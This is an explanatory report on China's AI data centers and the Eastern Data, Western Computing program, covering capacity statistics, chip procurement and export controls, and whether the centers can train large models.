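# China's Intelligent Computing Centers and the Eastern Data, Western Computing Program

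## What is an intelligent computing center, and what does the hub system ask of it?

An intelligent computing center (智算中心) is a data center built around chips specialized for AI calculations. Its customers use it to develop, train and run AI models. Local governments, state-owned telecom companies and private investors across China announced hundreds of such projects in 2023 and 2024, and the central government has tried to fit them into a national program called Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算). The program concentrates data centers in eight designated regions, called hubs, and sends computing work from the crowded east to the less populated west and north. Officials drew up the program in 2021, before the AI boom, with cloud services and big data in mind, and later adapted it to include AI training.

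### Eight hubs and ten clusters

In May 2021 four central bodies, led by the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued the program's founding document, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, an implementation plan for computing hubs. The planners' starting point was that demand for computing comes mostly from the big urban regions, where large data centers compete for land, water and electricity, while Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia have plenty of renewable power and a climate that makes cooling cheap. They also wanted to prevent a rush of uncoordinated building that would leave supply out of line with demand.

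Planners divided the work by urgency. The western hubs would take jobs that can wait, such as back-end processing, offline analysis and backup storage. Services that need a quick reply, such as video calls, remote medicine and AI inference (running a finished model to answer users), would go to clusters with a one-way network delay of no more than about 20 milliseconds. High-frequency trading and connected cars would rely on smaller data centers inside the cities, with a delay limit of 10 milliseconds. The document does not mention training AI models.

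The government formally launched the program in February 2022. It designated ten clusters within the hubs as sites for large data centers. A hub that spans several provinces could have up to two clusters, and a hub within a single province could have one.

| Hub | Part of China | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | East | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | East | Yangtze Delta demonstration zone (where Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang meet); Wuhu |
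| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao Greater Bay Area | East (south coast) | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Southwest | Tianfu; Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Southwest | Gui'an |
| Inner Mongolia | North | Horinger |
| Gansu | Northwest | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Northwest | Zhongwei |

The first three hubs are eastern. Chengdu–Chongqing lies far inland, but its cities are so large that the planners grouped it with the east as a source of demand. The remaining four are the program's western hubs.

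### The official definition

The Chinese government defined intelligent computing centers in October 2023, in the glossary of the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued with five other central bodies. Such a center combines ordinary processors (CPUs) with AI chips on a large scale and supplies "the compute, data, and algorithms needed for AI applications", from model development through training to inference. The definition also includes software, up to the tools customers use to build applications. But the ministry set no threshold for "large-scale". A hall with a few hundred AI chips can qualify as well as a campus with tens of thousands, so the number of centers is a poor guide to capacity.

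MIIT also recognizes general-purpose data centers, which run mainly on CPUs and handle websites, databases, payments and office software, and supercomputing centers, which run scientific simulations such as weather forecasts, usually in high-precision 64-bit arithmetic. An intelligent computing center gets most of its speed from accelerators, chips that do many simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors are the best-known examples in China, and Chinese sources count them in "cards". The categories have begun to overlap. A site in Zhengzhou that belongs to the national supercomputing network has 60,000 Chinese-designed AI cards, and 央视财经's *视频丨从“建算力”到“织算网”我国算力建设将转向新阶段* (2026) describes how it uses the same machines for scientific computing and AI training.

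### Units, number formats and two kinds of fullness

Officials measure capacity in floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part) per second, or FLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, and one PFLOPS, which Chinese sources shorten to P, is a thousandth of that. MIIT equates 1 EFLOPS with about 500,000 mainstream server CPUs or five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. According to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）*, a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院), a government research institute, pre-training a large foundation model requires an EFLOPS-class center with 10,000 high-end cards. A center on the order of 100 P is enough for inference, or for training a model with around ten billion parameters or fewer.

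These are peak speeds, which no real job sustains, and they depend on the number format. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits and FP16 in 16. The shorter format is less precise but adequate for most of the arithmetic in AI training, and chip designers have built special circuits for it. Nvidia rates its A100 at 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32 and 312 trillion in FP16 on those circuits, sixteen times as many. The ratio differs from chip to chip, so converting a national total from one format to the other requires knowing which chips make up the total.

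A data center's rack-up rate (上架率) is the share of its racks that hold installed equipment. An operator that has filled 800 of 1,000 racks with servers reports 80%, even if every server is idle. Utilization is the share of installed computing capacity that is doing work. There is no single way to measure it. One operator may count the cards it has rented out, while another may count the hours its cards are busy.

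English-language sources often confuse the rack-up rate with the utilization rate. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the national rack-up rate as 71.4% at the end of June 2026. *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (People's Daily, 2026) calls the same number a "utilization rate".

### What the government ordered in 2023

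The October 2023 plan set yearly targets. The third row of the table follows from the two above it.

| Target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity (EFLOPS) | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| Intelligent share of the total | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Implied intelligent capacity (EFLOPS) | 55 | 78 | 105 |
| Intelligent computing centers | 30 | 40 | 50 |

China had 25 intelligent computing centers in operation in 2022 and more than 20 under construction, according to 中国信息通信研究院's *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023年）* (2023). Finishing the centers under construction would nearly meet the target of 50, which China passed two years early.

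MIIT wanted new intelligent computing centers concentrated in the western hubs and in places with a solid base in AI. The second category is broad enough to include Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, and could also include many provincial capitals with a university and a technology park. The ministry also told officials to review new projects more closely, but did not ban them, in areas where the overall rack-up rate (上架率, translated as "availability rate" in the English version of the plan) was below 50%. Because this rate measures whether servers are installed and not whether they are used, a region could reach 50% by installing servers that nobody used.

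In December 2023, five authorities, including the planning commission and the new National Data Administration, issued a second plan. By the end of 2025, more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity was to be in the national hubs, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). All eight hubs count toward that share, so a new center in Hebei or Guangdong helps meet the target as much as one in Gansu. The target therefore steers new capacity into the hubs, but not necessarily to the west.

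The December plan also changed which computing work was meant for the west. In an interview published as 人民日报's *促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), an official of the National Data Administration listed the work that tolerates delay and can therefore move west, starting with the training and inference of AI models. Computing for self-driving cars and securities trading would stay close to its users. In 2021 the planners had counted inference among the services that need quick replies, so officials had both added training to the west's work and relaxed their view of how quickly inference must respond.

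The same official described the national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网), which is meant to connect the hubs. It would link scheduling platforms at the national, regional, provincial and city levels, so that a user in one province could use machines in another. Western hubs would also pair with particular eastern and central cities so that work could be sent between them.

### Where the totals stand

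周 and 唐 report that intelligent computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. That implies about 789 EFLOPS a year earlier, which agrees with the 788 that a vice minister announced in August 2025, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). By the end of September, capacity had risen to 2,592 EFLOPS, up 146% in a year, according to 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026).

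The 2,185 EFLOPS figure is explicitly in FP16, while the 105 EFLOPS that the 2023 plan implied for 2025 was almost certainly in FP32. The twentyfold difference therefore does not mean that China overshot its target by that much.

The 2023 plan doesn't name a number format, but two pieces of evidence suggest that its targets are in FP32. 国家数据局's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) puts the total for all kinds of computing at the end of 2024 at 280 EFLOPS and labels the figure FP32. That total falls between the plan's targets of 260 EFLOPS for 2024 and 300 for 2025, and it would make no sense in the series if the targets were in FP16. The ministry also equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Each has a peak of roughly 100 PFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 32-bit, so five of them make 1 EFLOPS only in FP32.

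The switch sharply raised the official figure for intelligent capacity. At the end of 2024, 90 of the country's 280 EFLOPS were intelligent, according to 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*. Six months later the official figure for intelligent capacity was 788. The increase reflects the ministry's change of unit, not the installation of eight times the country's existing stock of AI chips.

The plan's target can be roughly converted to FP16. The market research firm IDC estimated intelligent capacity in 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, according to 环球网's *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号*. If IDC counted about the same machines in FP16, the FP16 figure is about eight times the official 90, and the plan's target of 105 corresponds to roughly 850 EFLOPS in FP16. 赵 (2026), in *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二*, reports from the National Data Administration's yearly survey that capacity was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, which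 would be nearly twice the target. This estimate is soft because IDC has its own methods. The safer comparison, for 2024, also shows capacity above target, at 90 EFLOPS against an implied 78, both most likely in FP32.

| Date | EFLOPS | What it covers | Format | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 280 | All computing | FP32 | 国家数据局 |
| End of 2024 | 90 | Intelligent | Not stated; probably FP32 | 全国数据资源统计调查工作组 |
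| June 2025 | 788 | Intelligent | Not stated; FP16, judging by the growth rate | 环球网 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Intelligent | FP16 | 赵 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Intelligent | FP16 | 周 and 唐 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Intelligent | Not stated; probably FP16 | 周 and 赵 |

Computing totals can differ in what they count as well as in number format. For 2023, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (中国信息通信研究院, 2025), from the government's research institute, gives one total of 230 EFLOPS for data centers and another of 435 EFLOPS for computing equipment shipped over about six years. The two agencies that publish current figures, the National Data Administration and MIIT, may also count differently. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reported the National Data Administration's figure of 2,450 EFLOPS in FP16 for the end of July 2026. Combined with MIIT's numbers, that would mean growth of 265 EFLOPS in July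 and only 142 in the following two months. In November 2026, *算力总规模位居世界第二 我国推进具身智能等领域数据标准制定* (吴 and 刘, 2026) gave 3.1 million PFLOPS, or 3,100 EFLOPS, for computing of all kinds. It did not state a format, so the figure cannot be compared with the 280 EFLOPS of two years before.

### The plan to 2030

MIIT's plan for the information and communications sector under the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity for 2030, along with 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The target has no stated number format, but People's Daily describes it as an increase of more than fivefold over 2025. That fits the FP16 figure of 1,590 EFLOPS, since going from 1,590 to 9,800 is an increase of 5.2 times. The target implies growth of about 44% a year,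 which is ambitious by most standards but far slower than the 177% growth in the year to June 2026.

Officials now describe an "8+10+3" layout, which adds three "computing-electricity coordination zones" to the eight hubs and ten clusters. Data centers and power supply are to develop together in these zones. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that a top-level decision in April 2026 made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground city pipelines and logistics.

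The sector plan adds two tiers below the hubs: regional centers and small "edge" sites near users. It also calls for clusters of 10,000 to more than 100,000 GPUs. He Baohong, chief engineer of the government's research institute, told the 2026 computing conference that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether people can find, schedule and use the computing resources in them.

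## Who built the centers, and which chips did they buy?

The central government set the targets, but local governments, the state telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) and private investors built most of the centers. US export controls and Chinese policy then narrowed their choice of chips.

### Three kinds of builder

Provincial and city governments, often acting through companies they own, wanted investment and growth. Che's *Tech war* quotes an employee of a Chinese AI chip start-up who described provinces rushing to support data centers with little thought to how the centers would operate once finished. In April 2024, Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, a government research body, warned that many places were building to suit their suppliers' sales plans rather than market demand. In May 2024, Jixi, a coal-mining city in the northeast,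 signed a deal with a construction company from Hainan, in the far south. The company was to invest 14 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in a data center that would use only Chinese suppliers.

The state operators already ran data centers and the networks between them, and they wanted to sell computing power as a service. China Telecom's cloud subsidiary, 天翼云 (2024), says it builds its own centers and also connects other owners' machines to its scheduling platform, Xirang (息壤), so that customers can rent either. Prestige mattered too. According to 科技日报 (2024), the agency that supervises China's central state-owned companies put China Mobile's center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, on its list of ten "super projects" for 2023.

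A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments built centers without considering real demand because they assumed that government bodies and state-owned firms would buy the computing power (Malay Mail, July 2025). Many private projects also received public money. Most data centers in China have received some form of state funding, according to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025).

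### How many centers, and how much money?

Published counts of the centers run from about 150 to 7,000. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that builders had announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and that about 150 of the new centers were running by the end of 2024. Che cites a count of more than 250 from CCID Consulting, a government-backed research firm. Chen Yili, an engineer at the industry ministry's research institute, told a conference in June 2025 that the ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers.

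| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 2023 and 2024 | Projects announced, including some that nobody finished |
| More than 250 | June 2024 | Centers built or under construction, whenever the project began |
| About 150 | End of 2024 | New centers finished and running |
| At least 7,000 | June 2025 | Licensed computing centers, almost certainly of every kind |

These figures are compatible. Many announced projects had not broken ground by mid-2024, and many under construction then were still unfinished at the end of the year. The 7,000 must include ordinary data centers, since the ministry's target for intelligent computing centers was only 50.

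Reuters reviewed government procurement documents for computing centers and found that purchases rose from just over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The total for 2025 had reached 12.4 billion by July, most of it in Xinjiang, a far-western region outside the eight hubs.

Those documents cover only part of the investment. The Jixi deal alone was worth more than half of the 2024 total. The three procurement totals add up to 39.5 billion yuan, or about $5.5 billion. In November 2025 Reuters reported, also from government tenders, that AI data center projects had received more than $100 billion of state funding since 2021. The Reuters figure covers two more years, but that cannot explain an eighteenfold difference. It probably also includes the full value of projects, including buildings and power supply, and a wider range of state bodies.

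### The operators' large centers

By the end of June 2024, China Mobile had opened 13 intelligent computing centers with a combined 19.6 EFLOPS, according to 科技日报. The Hohhot center, which went fully live on June 28, accounted for 6.7 EFLOPS, and the other twelve averaged about 1.1 each. Hohhot had ten times the combined computing power of the eight older data centers around it.

科技日报 gives the number of accelerators at Hohhot as 19,000 in one place and about 20,000 in another. The total of 6.7 EFLOPS therefore works out to between 335 and 353 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) per card. No accelerator on sale in 2024 came close to that speed in FP32, so the total must be in FP16.

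| Chip | Approximate peak in FP16 (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280 to 400, depending on the version |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 312 |
| Nvidia H100 and H800 | 989 |
| **Hohhot average** | **335 to 353** |

The average fits a center filled mostly with Ascend 910Bs, though other domestic chips of similar speed would fit too. The foreign cards are harder to identify. 科技日报 reports that domestic chips supply more than 85% of Hohhot's computing power, while Yicai reports that 85% of the chips are domestic. Both can be true only if the foreign cards are about as fast as the domestic ones, which suggests they are A100s or A800s. If 15% of the cards were H800s, they would supply over 40% of the computing power. But Yicai may have reworded the same statistic, in which case about 1,000 H800s would also fit.

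China Mobile's next large center, in Harbin, runs on 18,000 domestic accelerators, according to Che. The company told Yicai in April 2024 that its centers in Hohhot, Harbin and Guiyang would together have the equivalent of almost 60,000 cards, which implies roughly 20,000 for Guiyang.

China Telecom began building a center for 15,000 cards in Lingang, a district of Shanghai, in early 2024. On March 22 it opened the first part, a liquid-cooled pool of 10,000 domestic cards. The company's announcement, *全国首个国产单池万卡液冷算力集群正式启用* (天翼云, 2024), describes it as the first domestic cluster of that size in commercial operation and mentions eight partners as its first users. By July the company had a second 10,000-card domestic pool, in Beijing. It still offered customers both Chinese and foreign accelerators.

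Yicai reported that China Unicom planned to spend about 4 billion yuan on AI servers in 2024, in its first bulk purchase of them. China Telecom had paid about 8.4 billion yuan for 4,175 AI servers, or about 2 million yuan each. At that price, Unicom's budget would buy about 2,000 servers. With the usual eight cards per server, they would hold about 16,000 cards, enough to fill a center nearly the size of Harbin's.

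### Export controls and the gray market

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China without a license. Nvidia then designed two chips with slower links between them, the A800 and H800, for the Chinese market, and large Chinese companies stockpiled them. A year later the US government restricted those too, and Nvidia offered the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's peak speed.

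Buyers who wanted faster chips could go to the gray market, where intermediaries resell chips that Nvidia is not allowed to ship to China. At the peak of the boom, an H100 cost up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) there, according to MIT Technology Review. In November 2025, Reuters found that Nvidia's H200 and B200 were still widely available in China, although US rules barred both at the time.

By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. That is about 750,000 yuan per card, including the rest of the server. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices come from one person in the trade, but other reporting confirms that Blackwell machines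 reach China. Bloomberg traced a rack of Blackwell GB300s back to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to Bonifacic's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (2026).

### From informal orders to a domestic-only rule

Officials began steering state-backed centers toward domestic chips well before they issued a formal rule. Che reported in 2024 that many government-backed projects had "tacit orders" to favor domestic processors, accelerators and memory. The all-domestic projects in Harbin, Lingang and Jixi fit that account. The preference still allowed exceptions, such as Hohhot, where a minority of the chips were foreign.

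In November 2025 Reuters reported much stricter guidance, citing two people familiar with it. New data center projects that had received any state money could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on those further along. The guidance covered the H20, which Nvidia could legally sell to China, and also the H200 and B200, which it could not, so officials evidently expected to find gray-market chips in state-funded centers.

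Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces, and they did not identify the agency that issued it. One source said a private company in a northwestern province had received state funding and planned to use Nvidia chips, but suspended its project before breaking ground.

A year later, compliance looked uneven. A Reuters review, published in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), identified more than $3 billion (S$3.9 billion) of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia processors, from the wealthy coast to remote western provinces. A project with no state money could use such chips without breaking the Chinese rule, but most Chinese data centers have some state money, so some of these projects probably fell under it. Provincial policy also varies in strength. Guangdong, for example,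 "encourages" builders to choose domestic chips first, according to 中财网's *昇腾超节点放量加速* (2026), a summary of brokers' research.

The state operators now buy domestic chips in much larger numbers, mostly as "supernodes", groups of accelerators linked so closely that they can work almost as one machine. *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (九九, 2026) reports that China Mobile invited bids for 3,840 supernode cards in July 2026, partly to expand the Hohhot center. Four weeks later China Mobile announced the winners, bringing two rounds of purchases to more than 10,000 Huawei Ascend cards for 3.35 billion yuan, according to 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026).

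A bigger order followed in the autumn, when China Mobile chose five makers of domestic-chip servers to supply 20,480 cards for 11.6 to 11.7 billion yuan, with delivery in 30 days, according to 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026). That is about 570,000 yuan per card, including switches and storage, compared with less than 335,000 in the summer rounds. The autumn tender was for "new-generation" equipment, so prices for the same machine did not necessarily rise.

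In November China Mobile invited bids for another 52,160 cards, according to *运营商智算集采放量 超节点产业链加速扩容* (程, 2026). Together, the two batches would equip more than three centers the size of the one in Hohhot. China Telecom capped its own supernode tender at 25.8 billion yuan. Most of the 40,000 "high-performance" servers that China Telecom bought in June are probably ordinary servers, although 智东西 also counts them as part of the AI buildout. They cost about 290,000 yuan each, while the company's AI servers cost seven times as much in 2023 and 2024.

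### Nvidia's brief return

In January 2026, the US government eased its policy and began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. By May it had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped".

The Chinese government then became the main obstacle. The Information reported that in July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might stay below 200,000, and officials wanted companies to prefer domestic chips for inference. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had US permission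 for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 of the chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to roughly 590 EFLOPS in FP16, or 23% of the 2,592 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity that China reported for the end of September.

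Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but its interim chief executive announced on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Estimates of Nvidia's remaining market share in China conflict. The company put its share at zero in November 2025, down from 95% in 2022. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate of 55% for 2025 as a whole, from an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research. That estimate covers a period when Nvidia was still selling H20s, and the company's figure presumably excludes the gray market. Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). He relied on Huawei's own data, but the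 forecast in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) is consistent with his claim.

### Not enough domestic chips

Chinese chipmakers have not been able to fill the gap. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by August 2026, and Liang (2026) judged in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. A month later, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity in November, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. SMIC cannot expand quickly because US sanctions keep it from buying the most advanced manufacturing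 equipment.

Huawei's output is still substantial. 中财网 reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 supernodes built with its 910C chip. The standard version holds 384 chips, so the total could be close to 400,000. The 910C's successor, the 950, is already in large-scale commercial use, and Huawei has brought forward the launch of the 960 series to 2027.

A new US rule is likely to worsen the shortage. Since November 19, 2026, data centers outside the United States have needed a US license to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. Hutong estimates that Chinese companies had been getting about 30% of their AI computing from overseas centers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected that supply to equal about one million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. China's reported domestic capacity in September equaled about 2.6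 million H100s. Companies that lose access abroad will have to compete for chips and computing time at home.

### The case for the domestic rule, and its cost

Security of supply is the strongest argument for requiring domestic chips, and events in 2026 strengthened it. A center designed around the H200 would have needed permission from two governments and Nvidia's continued cooperation, and by November it could not have counted on any of the three. Ascend chips are scarce, and a change of policy in Washington can make them harder to manufacture, but it cannot stop Huawei from delivering them.

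The rule also guarantees Chinese chip designers a market. Reuters reported in 2025 that some of their products already rivaled some of Nvidia's, but that developers used to Nvidia's reliable software were reluctant to switch. State-funded centers give the designers revenue and give programmers a reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips. This helped more when domestic chips were hard to sell. Now that the chips sell out, another guaranteed order mostly determines who gets them, and it increases supply only later, if it helps pay for new factories.

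Domestic chips make the centers harder for customers to use. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that domestic accelerators worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to train or use a foreign model needed Nvidia cards and could not use government-owned centers. Software can partly solve this problem. At Hohhot, China Mobile has a team that moves customers' models from one kind of chip to another, though customers with Nvidia cards would not need this extra work.

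Experts told Che that chips from different domestic brands are hard to configure together, especially in clusters of more than 10,000 chips. Many centers also combine Nvidia and Ascend chips, which use different software, and Reuters reported that this complicates the plan to join the centers into one national cloud service. A strict domestic-only rule would keep Nvidia chips out of new centers but would not make the Chinese brands compatible.

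The rule also slows the growth of total capacity while domestic factories cannot meet demand. Chinese companies must do without the H200s that officials keep out or replace them with chips that are already sold out. Planners seem to accept that some foreign technology will remain. A draft five-year plan for a $295 billion national network of AI data centers calls for 80% homegrown technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). Even that share may be hard to reach on schedule. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that local chip production may be too limited to meet the plan's 2028 timeline.

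## Can the centers train large models?

The largest centers can train large models. China Telecom trained a 115-billion-parameter language model at its Shanghai center in 2024, and in 2026 the delivery company Meituan trained one with 1.6 trillion parameters on domestic chips. But most developers of such models are large companies that worked closely with Huawei. An ordinary customer renting chips in a public center would probably find it much harder to train one.

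### One job on thousands of cards

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A large model does not fit in the memory of one card. An Ascend 910B has 64 GB, while the parameters of China Telecom's TeleChat2-115B take up 230 GB at two bytes each. The other values that the software tracks during training bring the total to about 1.8 TB.

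Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, describe how China Telecom's engineers divided the work. In their largest configuration, with 6,144 cards, they split the model's layers into eight groups and spread the calculations within each layer over eight cards, so one copy of the model occupied 64 cards. The cluster held 96 copies, each reading different text. A training step went as follows:

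1. Each copy received eight passages of about 8,000 tokens and predicted every next token in them. The cards passed results along from layer to layer.
2. Each copy worked backward through its layers to calculate gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the error.
3. The 96 copies exchanged their gradients and averaged them.
4. The cards updated the parameters, which made all the copies identical again, and started the next step.

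Each step covered about 6 million tokens, so 10 trillion tokens took about 1.6 million steps. No card can begin a new step until the slowest card has finished the previous one. A congested link therefore delays thousands of cards, and one failed card usually stops them all.

Engineers limit the lost work by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the other training values. After a failure, they replace the faulty part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the training done since it was saved. Wang and colleagues counted 184 hardware failures during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. More than a third involved the cards' high-speed memory or the optical modules that connect fiber cables to the machines. Stricter inspections and faster recovery brought the average time between failures to four days. The longest unbroken run lasted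 12 days.

*云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* (丁, 张 and colleagues, 2024) describes how China Mobile's engineers worked on the same problems with a cluster three times as large, linking 18,432 domestic accelerators. They kept the imbalance in traffic between network links below 10% and halved the time needed to resume from a checkpoint. They also reached more than 35 GB/s in All-Reduce, the operation that combines the gradients. At that speed, accelerators that each hold a sixty-fourth of TeleChat2's gradients could combine them in well under a second.

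The study does not identify the site. Its card count is a better fit for China Mobile's Harbin center, which has 18,000 domestic accelerators, than for the one in Hohhot, where some cards are foreign. The engineers concluded that the cluster could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters and might later handle trillions. Their measurements support that conclusion for the network and storage, but a finished model would be stronger evidence.

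### How long a run takes

Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a model as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the software calculates the gradients. For TeleChat2, with 115 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6.9 × 10^24 operations.

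In Shanghai, Wang and colleagues reached 33.8% to 36.3% of the cluster's peak speed. At 35% of its 6.7 EFLOPS peak, China Mobile's Hohhot center would sustain 2.35 EFLOPS and finish the same job in about 34 days. This assumes all of its roughly 19,000 cards, domestic and foreign, can work on one model. In mid-2024, China Mobile's 12 other centers averaged 1.1 EFLOPS, and a center of that size would need almost seven months.

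If the team used 6,144 cards throughout, the Shanghai training run probably took 95 to 136 days of computing, depending on the version of the Ascend 910B. That would fit between March 2024, when the Shanghai pool opened, and September, when China Telecom announced the model.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Most of the newest large models instead use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. The whole model still has to fit in the cluster's memory, but the formula counts only the active parameters. This makes a large difference to what a center like Hohhot can do:

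| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time at Hohhot (35% of peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B | 115 billion | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 34 days |
| Dense trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | 296 days |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 (1.6 trillion in total) | About 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 50 days |

The last figure is optimistic, because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. Huawei reached 30% of peak when training its own mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend cards, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). Meituan seems to have done worse. It processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day on 50,000 cards, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). By the same formula, each card performed about 67 trillion useful operations per second, less than a quarter of the peak of even the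 slowest 910B. The formula omits some of the work of processing long texts, so the true efficiency was somewhat higher.

### Which sites train

The state operators planned from the start to train in a few places and serve users from many. China Mobile calls this "centralized training, distributed inference" (集中训练，分布推理), according to 环球网's *大模型算力爬坡,中国移动打造新型智算能力体系* (2024). Its first 12 sites ranged from the Beijing region and Guangdong to Ningxia and Heilongjiang. The company did not publish each site's role, but size is a good guide to it. Only Hohhot, Harbin and Guiyang were to have about 20,000 cards each. In June 2024 China Mobile said it had kept training jobs on 1,000 cards stable for more than 20 days. Jobs on 10,000 cards are harder to keep stable because failures happen about ten times as often.

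China Telecom divided the work differently. It put its first big training clusters, pools of 10,000 cards each, in Shanghai and Beijing to be close to the AI companies that might rent them. These are two of the country's most expensive cities, although training is the work best suited to the west. In July 2024, the company's cloud unit, Tianyi Cloud (天翼云), also announced centers for both training and inference in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui. China Telecom's sites in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Ningxia would supply computing from clean energy, while smaller inference pools would serve users in 31 provinces and at more than 1,000 edge sites.

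Even the operators' largest centers are now small by industry standards. The Hohhot center's 6.7 EFLOPS equal about 6,800 Nvidia H100s. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's own data center in Horinger, on the edge of the same city, has had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s since August 2026, about 12 times as many. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's power capacity for computing equipment at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion, and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

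Epoch AI bases the estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. It also assumes that about 76% of the planned cards are in place, which matches the reported rack-up rate for the area. The chips sit in several buildings, and Huawei may use them for many separate jobs. If it could use them all for one job, training the dense trillion-parameter model in the table would take about 25 days instead of 296.

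### Models trained on domestic chips

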